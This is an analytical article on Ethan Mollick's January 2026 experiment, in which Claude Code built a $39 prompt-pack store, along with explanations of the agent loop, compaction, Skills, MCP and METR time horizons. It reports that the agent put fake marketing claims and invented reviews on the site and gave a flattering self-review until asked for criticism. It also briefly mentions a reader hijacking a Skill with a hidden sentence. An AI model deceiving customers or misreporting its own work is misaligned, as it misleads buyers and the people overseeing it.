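# Ethan Mollick's experiment asking Claude Code to build a $1,000-a-month startup

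## Claude Code and the people using it in January 2026

In January 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, told Claude Code to come up with a business that would earn him $1,000 a month and build it without any work on his part. Claude Code built a website selling packs of prewritten prompts for AI models. Mollick removed the payment link, so the site could not sell anything. He described the experiment in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

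Claude Code is a product of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. In January 2026 it was not quite a year old. Programmers had used it from the start, and many other people began trying it over the Christmas holidays. Mollick wrote up his experiment largely for these newcomers.

### Chatbots and agents

Most people first met AI models through chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot replies to a message and leaves the user to act on the reply. If someone has a folder of forty receipt screenshots and needs an expense report, a chatbot can explain how to lay out the spreadsheet and which formula adds up a column, but the user still has to make the file. An agent gets access to the folder, opens each image, reads the date and amount, creates a spreadsheet with a row for every receipt and saves it next to the originals. *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of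 a later product for people who do not program, gives much the same job as an example.

The programmer Simon Willison long avoided the word "agent" because everyone seemed to mean something different by it. He eventually settled on the definition "an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which he repeats in *2025* (Willison, 2025). An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI that reads and produces text. A tool is an action that ordinary software carries out at the model's request, such as listing the files in a folder, running a program or opening a web page. The software returns the result to the model as text, and the model then writes its next request. If a program fails, the model receives the error message and can rewrite the program and run it again.

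ChatGPT could already run small programs in a closed-off environment in early 2023, but Claude Code worked on the user's own computer, with the user's own files, and could keep going for a long time before it needed further input.

### A programmers' tool with other uses

Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, joined Anthropic in September 2024 and started the project to learn how to write programs that call the company's models, not to make a product for the public. He told the journalist Casey Newton in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that he built the easiest thing he could. It ran in the terminal, the text-only window where programmers type commands, so he didn't have to design an interface. One early version could tell him what song he was listening to, which the model found out by writing a short program to query his music player,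 in a language Cherny does not know. When he released the tool inside Anthropic, a fifth of the company's engineers used it on the first day.

Anthropic released Claude Code to the public on 24 February 2025, and the release drew little attention. The tool came second in an announcement about a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It became generally available in May. An ordinary Claude subscription covered it, though Mollick told his readers they needed at least the $20-a-month plan to use it for any length of time. Heavy users paid $100 or $200 a month. Willison thought even the $200 plan was a substantial discount for them, because Anthropic otherwise bills for its models by the token, or word fragment, and a coding agent uses enormous numbers of tokens on a hard task.

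Claude Code's design did not restrict it to software projects. It writes and runs programs, so it can work on anything a program can create or change, including spreadsheets, slide decks, web pages and file names. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reported that people with no programming background were using it to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants.

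Earlier products were supposed to let anyone make software by describing it in plain language, a practice that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy named "vibe coding" in February 2025, but they tended to fail when a serious fault appeared. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios (*Anthropic's "infinite vibe coding machine"*, 2026) that as late as early summer 2025 "you still really had to understand the underlying architecture" of whatever the tool was building. Deni Ellis Béchard, an amateur coder, had the same experience, which he described in Scientific American's *Software is becoming something you speak into existence*. He got stuck with older tools on problems that a better coder would have solved easily, but when he described each problem to Claude Code in words, the program fixed it.

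Newton's own case is probably the closest to that of the customer Mollick was imagining, since he can write nothing more complicated than HTML, the markup language of web pages. In Platformer's *Claude Code for writers* he reported making a personal website in about an hour that he preferred to anything he had managed with Squarespace, a commercial website builder. He had to correct strange choices and outright errors along the way, and adding a blog took another half-day because the agent kept stopping to ask permission in his browser. He still does not understand the code. (Newton's partner works at Anthropic, which he discloses, and he suggested that doubtful readers try a competitor's tool.)

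Claude Code's terminal interface still deterred people. Mollick compared it to something from a 1980s computer lab, and Fortune (2026) reported that the word "Code" in the name was also putting people off. Anthropic had by then added Claude Code to its desktop application, and Mollick recommended that version to amateurs even though it had fewer features. On 12 January, a few days after his post, the company released Cowork. Willison judged it to be more or less Claude Code with a less intimidating interface and a barrier that keeps it away from files the user has not shared.

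### Opus 4.5 and the winter holidays

Claude Code is the software around a model, and Anthropic can replace the model. Mollick used Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025. Willison says he did not use Claude Code regularly before Opus 4.5, because he had to correct it so often that it was not clearly saving him time. With the new model, he wrote a year later in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026), "the default result was generally the right thing".

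The measured improvement looks smaller than that. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which models repair real software faults, Opus 4.5 at its highest setting beat Anthropic's previous best coding model by 4.3 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. The Decoder described Opus 4.5's lead over the best models from Google and OpenAI as slight. Anthropic also reported results on the two-hour exam it gives applicants for one of its engineering jobs. The model outscored every human candidate when Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel and selected among them, and it equalled the best candidate when it worked inside Claude Code with no time limit.

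A few points on a test could turn a tool people did not trust into one they used every day partly because long jobs magnify small gains in reliability, and long jobs were what people wanted to hand over. If a job takes 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish without a mistake in about 13% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will do so in about 61%. These numbers are invented, but small gains still add up over long jobs for real agents, even though they catch some of their own errors. This fits the impression of Willison (2026), who wrote on 4 January 2026 that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had become "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line".

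Price mattered too. Anthropic charged about a third as much for Opus 4.5 as for the previous Opus model. It also removed the special caps on subscribers' use of Opus, its largest model, so the more expensive plans now allowed roughly as much work with Opus as they had previously allowed with the smaller Sonnet.

Even so, the excitement did not start in November. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, found this odd and suggested in Interconnects' *Claude Code Hits Different* that a small change to the product, weeks after the model came out, might have caused the improvement he noticed. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that the real catalyst was the winter holiday, when people had time to set up Claude Code and experiment with it. Willison was among those who spent December doing so. Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025)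 doubled individual subscribers' usage limits from 25 to 31 December, and OpenAI doubled the limits on its own coding agent over the same holidays, as Geo News reported in *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday*. Toner's explanation seems better because it accounts for the delay without assuming a software change that nobody has identified, though they could both be right.

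The most widely shared statement came from Cherny himself. In a 27 December post that Willison (2025) reproduced, he wrote that he had completed 259 pull requests (packages of changes submitted to a shared body of code) in the previous thirty days, adding about 40,000 lines and removing 38,000. "Every single line was written by Claude Code + Opus 4.5", he wrote. He said that a year earlier Claude had struggled to write basic terminal commands and could work for only seconds or minutes at a time. Cherny was describing his own product, used on code he knew well. In the later interview with Newton, he said coding was "solved" for the fairly simple projects he works on, but not for the huge, complicated systems that some of Anthropic's customers maintain.

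Usage figures show that enthusiasm for Claude Code was widespread. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $1 billion at the start of December 2025. By 12 February 2026, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), that rate had passed $2.5 billion and weekly users had doubled since New Year's Day. Every reports that Anthropic had been sketching a version for non-programming work before Christmas, and sped it up after seeing over the holidays how many people were already using Claude Code that way. The team built this version, Cowork, in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code.

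Mollick presented Claude Code as one of a new generation of coding tools and named two similar competitors: OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2, and Google's Antigravity, running Gemini 3. Willison had found that Codex, too, became dependable for his work in November. Béchard thought Claude Code built websites faster. Any of the three could probably have produced a working site from Mollick's instruction, but Axios pointed out that turning a prototype into a secure product that a company can maintain often still took somebody with real programming skill.

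All of this describes the tools as they were that winter. By late November 2026, Willison was writing that a newer Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, could build any software a person could imagine and clearly describe.

### Mollick and the prompt pack

Mollick studies entrepreneurship, and he co-founded a startup before he became a professor. His best-known early research, on crowdfunding, examined what distinguishes Kickstarter projects that reach their funding goals from those that don't. Since the arrival of ChatGPT he has written mainly about AI, in the book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) and in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. In many of the newsletter's posts, he gives a new model or tool a practical job and reports what he typed and what came back. While writing the Claude Code post, he also had the agent build a game about the rise and fall of civilisations, and every few minutes he asked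 for something harder, such as plate tectonics or family trees for the rulers. He was sure that a competent programmer would find plenty wrong with it. His demonstrations are usually a single run of one task, and he presents them as a way for readers to see what has become possible.

Claude Code picked prompt packs as the product for Mollick's business, and people have been selling these for only a few years. A prompt is the text a person gives an AI model to tell it what to do. A prompt that specifies the audience, the format and the things to avoid tends to produce a better, less bland answer than a vague one. A prompt pack is a collection of prompts, usually with blanks to fill in, for people who would rather buy good prompts than learn to write them. One for estate agents might include a template for a property listing, with gaps for the number of bedrooms and the sort of buyer the agent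 hopes to attract. The customer downloads the pack, copies a prompt into ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, fills in the gaps and uses the answer.

Sellers offer prompt packs on their own websites and on marketplaces such as Etsy, Gumroad and PromptBase. They aim them mostly at people such as marketers, freelancers and small-business owners, who use chatbots for work without much interest in how they function. Claude Code settled on sets of 500 prompts for professional users at $39, or about eight cents a prompt. The product suited an agent told to do everything itself, because a language model can write all the text and buyers download it, leaving no stock to hold and nothing for Mollick to post.

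## What Mollick asked for and what Claude Code delivered

"Claude Code and What Comes Next" opens with the example of Claude Code's prompt shop. Mollick published the post in *One Useful Thing* on 7 January 2026. He describes the shop in one paragraph and how Claude Code tested the site in another further down, and he added a little more in the comments. Most of the post explains how the software works and how amateurs can start using it.

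### The command and the 74 minutes

Mollick gave Claude Code a single command of three sentences. He asked it to come up with a web-based or software-based startup idea that would make him $1,000 a month, and to carry it out. He was to do nothing "except run some program you give me once". He also said that he should need no coding knowledge and that everything had to work well.

Mollick's request specified the income and the effort, but very little else. He named no product, type of customer or budget, and did not say whether the $1,000 meant sales or profit. He also did not say that the business had to be honest, which most people would think too obvious to mention to a human assistant.

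Claude Code first asked Mollick three multiple-choice questions. After he answered, it decided to sell packs of 500 prompts for $39 and began to build. It worked for an hour and fourteen minutes without further input and produced "hundreds of code files and prompts". That description counts the software and the prompts for sale together, so it doesn't show how large the program was. If Claude Code wrote all 500 prompts in that time, it averaged nearly seven a minute while also writing the software.

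At the end, Claude Code gave Mollick one file. Running it created the website and put it on a server where anyone with the address could open it. The site offered the promised pack through a payment link that, according to One Useful Thing, "did actually work and would have collected money". The site was also full of what Mollick called "very sketchy fake marketing claims". He removed the payment link and left the rest online for his readers to see.

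In building the startup, Claude Code did almost exactly what Mollick had asked. It needed him only to answer its three questions and run the file.

### Claude Code as its own customer

Mollick next gave Claude Code a task other than programming. He asked it to test the live site as several different personas and write him a report. In marketing and design, a persona is an invented typical customer, such as a freelance copywriter who has an hour to spare and dislikes jargon. Designers use personas to notice what a particular group of visitors would miss or object to. Claude Code took control of the browser on Mollick's computer, opened the shop's site and scrolled through it much as a human visitor would.

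The report was "pretty optimistic". Mollick knew that AI models tend to be sycophantic, flattering users or telling them what they seem to want to hear, so he asked for a more critical report. He thought the second report was better at identifying the site's likely problems, and it picked out the fake reviews. He said he could easily have told Claude Code to act on its own suggestions, but he does not report having done so.

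The site was the same for both reports, and only the request had changed. That makes the favourable report close to worthless as evidence about the shop, and an owner who had stopped there might well have believed it was ready for customers. The second report is more interesting, because it means the agent could recognise invented reviews as a fault in a site it had just built, at least once Mollick told it to look for faults. (Why it had written them in the first place is a separate question.)

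A language model simulated the visitors in both reports, so neither amounts to user testing in the ordinary sense, which involves watching people try to use a product. Such a test costs almost nothing and can turn up a confusing page or a testimonial that looks made up, but it can't show whether a real copywriter would pay $39.

### Mollick's own part

Mollick's tasks did not require him to read or write code. He wrote the command, answered three questions, ran a file, asked for the persona test and then a harsher version of it, and removed the payment link.

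Mollick second-guessed or overruled the agent only in the last two steps. His request for criticism led to a report that included the fake reviews, and removing the link kept anyone from paying because of them. If he had kept to his own terms and done nothing after running the file, the shop would have been open with the invented reviews still on it.

It helped that Mollick knew what to distrust. His command reads as though a complete novice wrote it, but according to his Wharton faculty profile, he co-directs the school's Generative AI Labs, which build prototypes and study how people can use AI. A novice could have typed the same command, received much the same website, and been pleased with the optimistic report.

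Mollick probably also supplied some things that he doesn't mention. A company that processes card payments normally needs to know who is receiving the money, and a public website needs a host. Either Mollick already had suitable accounts that Claude Code could use, or he opened them, or the program relied on services with fewer requirements than usual. He probably gave Claude Code permissions too. Casey Newton's agent kept stopping to ask for approval, whereas Mollick reports no interruptions in 74 minutes. He may have approved Claude Code's actions in advance, or he may not have counted clicking "yes" as input.

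Mollick warned his readers that an agent working unattended might delete the wrong files, run code with unintended effects or access sensitive data through the browser. He advised them to make backups, keep the agent to a dedicated folder and give it only what they were willing to lose.

### Gaps in the account

Mollick does not report the three multiple-choice questions or his answers, so it is unclear how much he shaped the business. If one question offered him a choice between, say, a subscription service, a browser extension and a digital download, then he helped choose the product. If they only asked about his preferred colours and the name of the shop, Claude Code came up with the idea alone. Mollick writes that the AI "decided" what he should sell, which suggests something closer to the second case.

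Mollick does not say how many times he tried. The post reads like an account of a single run, and it may be one, but he doesn't rule out other attempts. He also doesn't say which subscription he was on, how much of its allowance the run used or what the hosting cost.

Mollick also doesn't say how he established that the payment link worked, or whether a buyer would have received the 500 prompts after paying. The quality of the prompts, which matters most to a buyer, is unknown too. One reader on One Useful Thing asked whether they were any good, since "there are a lot of bad prompt vaults out there".

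Mollick mentioned the marketing plan only in the comments, where he wrote that Claude Code had proposed an "elaborate marketing strategy" that he thought would have improved the shop's chances. He did not publish it. "Proposed" suggests that nobody had carried out the plan, and a new website has no visitors until people hear of it. Either Mollick would have had to do more than run a program once, or Claude Code could have done the marketing by itself but the experiment ended before it tried.

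### A website without a sale

Mollick saw a working website with a working payment link, but he did not see a sale. In the post he wrote that he "strongly" suspected the shop would make the promised $1,000 if he ignored his conscience and sold the packs. This is an informed guess, since he studies startups and has founded one, but he had no figures on visitors or buyers to support it.

Mollick was more cautious when a reader doubted that anyone else could earn $1,000 a month from such a site. "I honestly don't know," he replied. He said that plenty of people make money from prompt packs and classes, and that it doesn't take many sales to reach $1,000 (26 a month would do it, before fees), but that it "certainly isn't a sure thing". Another reader expected the site to earn nothing. A third suggested testing the idea through AI Village, a public project that gives AI agents goals and lets people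 watch them work. That reader wanted Claude to build a new site and not to lie on it or in its marketing.

Commentators nevertheless repeated the guess along with the result, although nobody had earned the income. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, told his readers that Claude Code had come up with something that could earn the money, if one didn't mind ripping people off. Karpf, in *What comes next, if Claude Code is as good as people say*, accepted the $1,000 for the sake of argument and disputed only that it would last once everyone else gave their agents the same command.

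### What a single run can establish

Mollick's experiment showed that in January 2026 an agent available to ordinary subscribers could turn a three-sentence command into a public website that took payments. One success is enough to prove that this was possible, however many other people's attempts fail.

Mollick's single success is little evidence of how often the same command would succeed. If an agent managed a job like this one time in five, someone who tried it once would have a 20% chance of a success to write about, and someone who tried it five times would have a 67% chance of at least one. A reader who sees only the successful site can't tell how many attempts it took, or whether the agent would succeed every time. The problem gets worse when thousands of people try a new tool in the same few weeks, because those whose agents produced a broken page are less likely to publish an essay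 about it. If this really was Mollick's first try, his success makes a very low rate, such as one in a hundred, implausible. But it doesn't show whether the tool works half the time or nearly always, which someone deciding whether to rely on it would want to know.

There is also nothing to compare the result with. Mollick described the new tools as "a sudden capability leap" of the past month or so, but he didn't give the same command to an older model, or to Codex or Antigravity. A human baseline would have been useful too. One commenter on Karpf's post pointed out that it was already fairly easy to hire a cheap programmer to build a bad website with exploitative intentions, and that the small remaining obstacle had now gone. This seems right purely as a description of the product, since a page that sells a download is not difficult to build. It is more striking that nobody had to specify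 it.

In Sana's *Ethan Mollick*, a podcast interview from later in 2026, Mollick said that the newest models could turn a directory of messy files into a pretty good PhD-level thesis, but were still short on imagination about what would make a good topic. His remarks about research fit the prompt shop rather well. Claude Code carried the idea through to a finished site, but a great many people were already selling the same thing.

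### The conclusion Mollick drew

Mollick told a doubting reader that the specifics of the exercise mattered less than the idea "that there is a capability threshold being crossed". In the post itself, he concluded that AI models could now do "real, sustained work that actually matters" with the right agentic harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and procedures for long tasks.

The shop is good evidence for "sustained", because Claude Code spent 74 minutes on it without help, a long time by chatbot standards, and the result worked. It is much weaker evidence for "actually matters", since a $39 pack with fake reviews probably wouldn't have improved anyone's life. For that part of the claim, Mollick relied on other uses, such as research reports and checking credit card records for anomalies. He also cited his civilisation game, where Claude Code playtested each new version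 and, unlike earlier tools he had tried, "never got stuck or went in circles".

Mollick credited the change both to models that do more on their own and correct many of their mistakes, and to better harnesses, the software that surrounds the models. His run used both, so it's unclear from that run how much each contributed. One reader who regularly switched between several of these products thought the model mattered most. The reader found that Opus 4.5 could go for an hour or more without an incredibly dumb mistake, while Google's and OpenAI's models couldn't go five minutes without one, whatever harness they used.

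Mollick expected the effects to reach programmers first. He quoted Andrej Karpathy, who had never felt so far behind as a programmer and thought he could be ten times more powerful if he properly combined the tools of the past year. Mollick still wants people involved in the important decisions, partly so that not everything ends up as Claude would have done it. In the interview with Sana, he called the approach of StrongDM, a small security company, "the wrong way to go, ultimately". StrongDM forbids its staff to write code or even look at it. They give AI agents plans for the product, and some agents write the software while others try to break it. A human only approves the release. StrongDM has shipped products to customers this way.

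### The forecast

Mollick ends the post by predicting that new harnesses will make AI work for other kinds of knowledge work "in the near future", and that these harnesses will lead to changes.

The first part of Mollick's forecast came true in five days, when Anthropic released Cowork. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that it could threaten dozens of startups. At first only subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans could use it, and only on a Mac. Anthropic extended it to the $20 plan on 16 January, to business customers on 23 January and to Windows on 10 February. Its warnings about deleted files were much like Mollick's. The forecast was fairly safe, since Anthropic had been working towards such a product before he published. Even so, he told Sana that he had been somewhat surprised by how quickly agents arrived and how large their effect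 was.

Mollick changed his own buying advice accordingly. In February he published a new edition of his guide to AI products, which beSpacific reposted as *A Guide to Which AI to Use in the Agentic Era*. He said it differed greatly from earlier editions because, for the vast majority of people, using AI had meant talking to a chatbot until a few months before. On 30 June, Mollick (2026) announced "the twilight of the chatbots" in *One Useful Thing*. According to Willison (2026), the guide's 23 July edition was mostly about systems that could do many hours of human work in one go. For general office work, it named Cowork and a rival from OpenAI, ChatGPT Work. It no longer included Google's Gemini, because Google still had no established product of that kind.

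The second part of the prediction is too vague to check. Mollick did not say which changes he expected, or by when.

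## How Claude Code kept working for 74 minutes

Claude Code built the shop in many short steps. At each step, the model, Claude, specified an action, and the harness, Claude Code, carried it out.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a cycle in which the model gathers context (for instance, by listing files or searching the web), takes an action, and verifies the result. These three phases run together, and the model picks each step based on the result of the previous one. The harness supplies the tools, checks requests against the user's permission settings, and keeps a record of the conversation for the model to read at the next step.

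Mollick doesn't describe the individual steps of his run, so the following example is invented. Suppose the model has finished the shop's front page and now needs the page that customers see after paying, with a button for downloading the prompts. It sends the harness a command to create the page, and the harness confirms that the file exists. The model then starts the site on Mollick's computer and requests the new page, as a browser would. It gets an error message saying that the program can't find a file called "prompts". The model lists the files in the folder, finds that it named the file "all_prompts" half an hour earlier, changes one line of code and requests the page again, which now loads. A careful model might then write a three-line program to count the prompts, find that there are 488 and write twelve more to reach 500.

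The model made two mistakes in this example and corrected both without human help, because an ordinary program could flag each one.

The loop is much less useful for mistakes that don't produce an error. A program can easily test whether a page loads, but not whether a customer review is genuine or a prompt is worth eight cents. Anthropic advises users to give Claude Code a check it can run, such as a set of tests or a screenshot comparison, and warns that without one "the only thing deciding the agent is finished is the agent itself". Mollick's command included no such check, only the instruction to make sure everything worked well.

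The loop also uses a lot of text, because the model has to take in the whole conversation again at every step. If each step adds 1,000 words, the model takes in 1,000 words at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on. After 100 steps, the conversation is 100,000 words long and the model has taken in just over five million words in total. Claude Code caches text it has already sent, which makes the repetition cheaper, but the conversation still grows and eventually becomes too long for the model to take in at once.

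### Compaction

A model can take into account only the text in its context window. Mollick put the window's size at 150,000 words or more, but it has to hold the whole conversation, every document the agent reads, every image it takes and the standing instructions from the harness. One Useful Thing explains that ChatGPT handles long conversations by dropping the oldest part and improvising from the rest. That works for casual chat but would be a serious problem for an agent that lost the first half of a program while writing the second.

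Claude Code compacts the conversation when its context window is nearly full. The model writes a summary of the work so far, the harness clears the window, and the model continues from the summary. Mollick compared Claude Code to the hero of the film *Memento*, who has no lasting memory and reads his own tattoos to find out what he was doing.

He saw this happen while Claude Code was reviewing the finished site in his browser. To see how a review could fill the window, suppose, with invented numbers, that the window holds 150,000 words and Claude Code compacts at 140,000. The standing instructions take up 15,000 and the conversation from building the site takes up 95,000, so the review starts at 110,000. Each time Claude Code scrolls or clicks, it receives a new picture of the page and some text, which together take up as much room as 2,500 words. After twelve steps, the total reaches 140,000.

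The model then replaces the 125,000 words of conversation with 3,000 words of notes. With the standing instructions, the window now holds 18,000 words, which leaves room for another 48 steps before the agent must compact again. But the notes contain only about one word for every 40 in the original conversation.

The agent can recover some of what it lost, because the shop's code is still on the computer. If it needs to change the payment page, it can open the file again, but reading 20,000 words of code takes up as much room as eight steps of browsing. Anything that existed only in the conversation is gone unless it is in the notes.

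Mollick wrote that the notes give Claude "everything it needs to keep moving", but Anthropic says the summary may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. It keeps the user's requests and the most important pieces of code. An agent told at the start never to promise refunds might therefore promise them after a later compaction. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code rereads after it compacts. Compaction can also fail when a single file is so large that it immediately refills the window. Claude Code then stops after a few attempts and shows an error.

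Mollick credited compaction with letting Claude Code run for hours. That is surely right for longer jobs, but the 74-minute build may not have needed it, since he reports compaction only in the later review. Five hundred prompts of 100 words each come to 50,000 words, a third of the context window, so the whole build may have fitted inside it. Or Claude Code may have compacted during the build without Mollick mentioning it.

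### Skills

Compaction frees space in a nearly full window. Claude Code can also keep material out of the window until the model needs it. Mollick describes several ways it does this, but he doesn't say which ones the agent used to build the shop.

A Skill is a stored set of instructions for a particular kind of job. AI models can follow even a hundred pages of instructions well, but long instructions take up space in the context window, and somebody has to supply the right ones at the right moment. With Skills, the model chooses which instructions to load. It starts each session with only a short description of each Skill and loads the full text when a task seems to call for it. Loading twenty Skills of 3,000 words each would take up 60,000 words of the window, while twenty 40-word descriptions take up 800.

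Mollick's example is a Skill for creating websites, which would give the model instructions on how to build a good one and which tools to use. He also recommended a free collection of Skills by the programmer Jesse Vincent that covers a whole software project, from brainstorming to testing. People can write Skills in plain language, and the model will help them do it.

The saving depends on the model opening the relevant Skill based on a one-line description. If the description is vague, the model may never open the Skill, and the user may not notice. A Skill from a stranger carries a worse risk, because the model is supposed to follow the instructions in it. One reader of One Useful Thing reported hijacking a Skill by hiding a sentence in it, and advised people not to use any Skill they didn't trust completely, even if it looked legitimate.

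### Subagents

A subagent is a separate instance of a model that does part of the main agent's work. It has its own context window and instructions, and the user can give it fewer tools and permissions. When it finishes, it sends the main agent a summary. If a subagent reads 60,000 words about competing prompt packs and returns a 500-word report, the main agent's context window grows by only 500 words.

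Subagents can also work at the same time, and the main agent can give easy jobs to cheaper, faster models. For the shop, Claude Code might have started ten subagents and asked each to write 50 prompts for a different profession. Mollick had made his own subagents for research and creating images, but he mentions them as examples of what is possible and doesn't say whether Claude Code used them for the shop.

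Because each subagent has a separate window, it starts without information about what the others have done, unless the user makes a copy of the main conversation for it. Ten subagents writing prompts separately will probably produce ten versions of "write a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice", all of which have to be paid for. The main agent sees only their summaries, so it may miss the repetition or pass on a subagent's mistake as fact.

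### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside services. Connecting five AI products to 40 services would take 200 separate connectors without a shared standard. A shared standard reduces that to 45 implementations, because each product and each service has to support it only once.

A company that wants agents to use its service provides a program called an MCP server. The server gives the agent a list of tools, describing what each one does and what information it needs, and the agent can then request a tool the same way it requests a file. Mollick mentions servers from publishers for finding scientific papers and from payment companies for analysing financial data. He doesn't say whether one of these servers was involved in creating the shop's payment link. It didn't have to be, since sellers can generally create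 a link on a payment company's website and paste it into a page.

Tool descriptions take up room in the context window even when the agent never uses the tools, so connecting a dozen services can make an agent worse at its main job. By late 2026, Claude Code dealt with this by loading only tool names at first and fetching each full description when the model needed it. MCP also gives an agent more ways to do harm, because the agent can make changes on other people's computers that the user may not be able to undo.

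### Control of the browser

Mollick saw Claude Code use his browser. The model receives a picture of the page or its text, requests a click or a scroll, and then receives the result. This is more flexible than MCP because it works on any website, even if the owner hasn't provided a server. It also lets the agent find faults that don't produce error messages, such as white text on a pale background or a "buy" button far down the page.

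Browsing is slow, and it fills the context window quickly, as Mollick found. Models are also much worse at it than at programming. METR (2026) reports that, on the same measure of difficulty, models could manage visual computer tasks only a fortieth to a hundredth as long as the software tasks they could manage. It attributes this partly to poor perception. Reading and scrolling through a simple sales page is probably near the easy end of such work.

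### What METR's time horizons measure

A few weeks before Mollick's post, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an estimate that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes. A time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, expressed as the time a skilled human needs to do it. The estimate therefore doesn't show that the model could work for nearly five hours at a stretch, or that Mollick's 74 minutes was well within its limit.

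METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. (For some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate.) It then gives the tasks to an AI agent, with six attempts at each, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes through 50%. In symbols, if *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

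$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *k* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes. Combined with the 50% horizon, *h*, of 289 minutes, this gives a *k* of about 0.58. On that curve, the model has a 69% chance of completing a task that takes a human 74 minutes.

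That isn't an estimate of the shop's chances, because the curve is based on how long a job takes a human, and the 74 minutes were Claude Code's. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. If Claude Code worked five times as fast as a freelancer, the shop would have taken the freelancer about six hours, and the curve gives a job of that length a 46% chance of success. But an agent can also run for 74 minutes without achieving anything, so if Claude Code spent most of its time on mistakes, the job may have been much shorter.

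Nobody timed a human building the same shop, and it would be hard to decide what to time. Writing 500 prompts at five minutes each would take a person nearly 42 hours. METR wouldn't count that as a 42-hour task, because several people could split the work. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so the prompts would count as a five-minute task done 500 times. The website is closer to what METR means by a long task, because the payment link, the download and the pages all have to work together.

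Unlike METR's tasks, the shop also had no clear standard of success. METR scores its tasks automatically and has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Mollick's site would do well on an automatic test of whether the page loaded and the link worked, but a person who read the reviews would mark it down.

### How far to trust the figures

METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the researchers behind the measure wrote in METR (2026) that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The general trend is more dependable, with time horizons having doubled every six or seven months over the long run. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The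 doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Equal jumps in the horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

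Models soon became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a range of 5.3 to 66. In January Cotra, who has since joined METR, had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the best model at the end of the year, but by March she thought that much too cautious. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". It could hardly be more precise because only 5 of its 228 tasks took humans that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. In June METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

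METR responded with a new set of tests, presented on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where success was harder to check. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above it" within a year.

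Evidence from ordinary work supports the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on how the company's own researchers use agents. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). By comparison, the curve for the much older Opus 4.5 gives a 57% success rate for a three-hour task of METR's kind.

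Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, emphasizes this gap. He projected METR's measure forward from the models' scores on other tests and got a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, at 80% success. OpenAI's data on real tasks implied a figure 133 times smaller, about 12 minutes. His projection isn't a measurement by METR, and the exact ratio depends on it. Some gap would be expected if real jobs need knowledge of old code and of what colleagues want. Mollick's shop needed neither, because Claude Code started with an empty project and a customer who would accept nearly anything. That made the job easier than most paid programming.

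### Risks to the owner's computer

Because Claude Code can do almost anything on a computer, it can also do damage. Mollick's precautions, such as backups and a dedicated folder, protect against some of the dangers he named better than others.

To protect against lost files, Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, and pressing the escape key twice lets the user rewind to an earlier state. But an agent can also change or delete files by running commands in the terminal, and Anthropic warns that rewinding doesn't reverse such a change unless Claude had already used its editing tools on that file. An agent tidying up a folder of old photographs could therefore delete them for good. A backup protects against this if the agent can't reach it.

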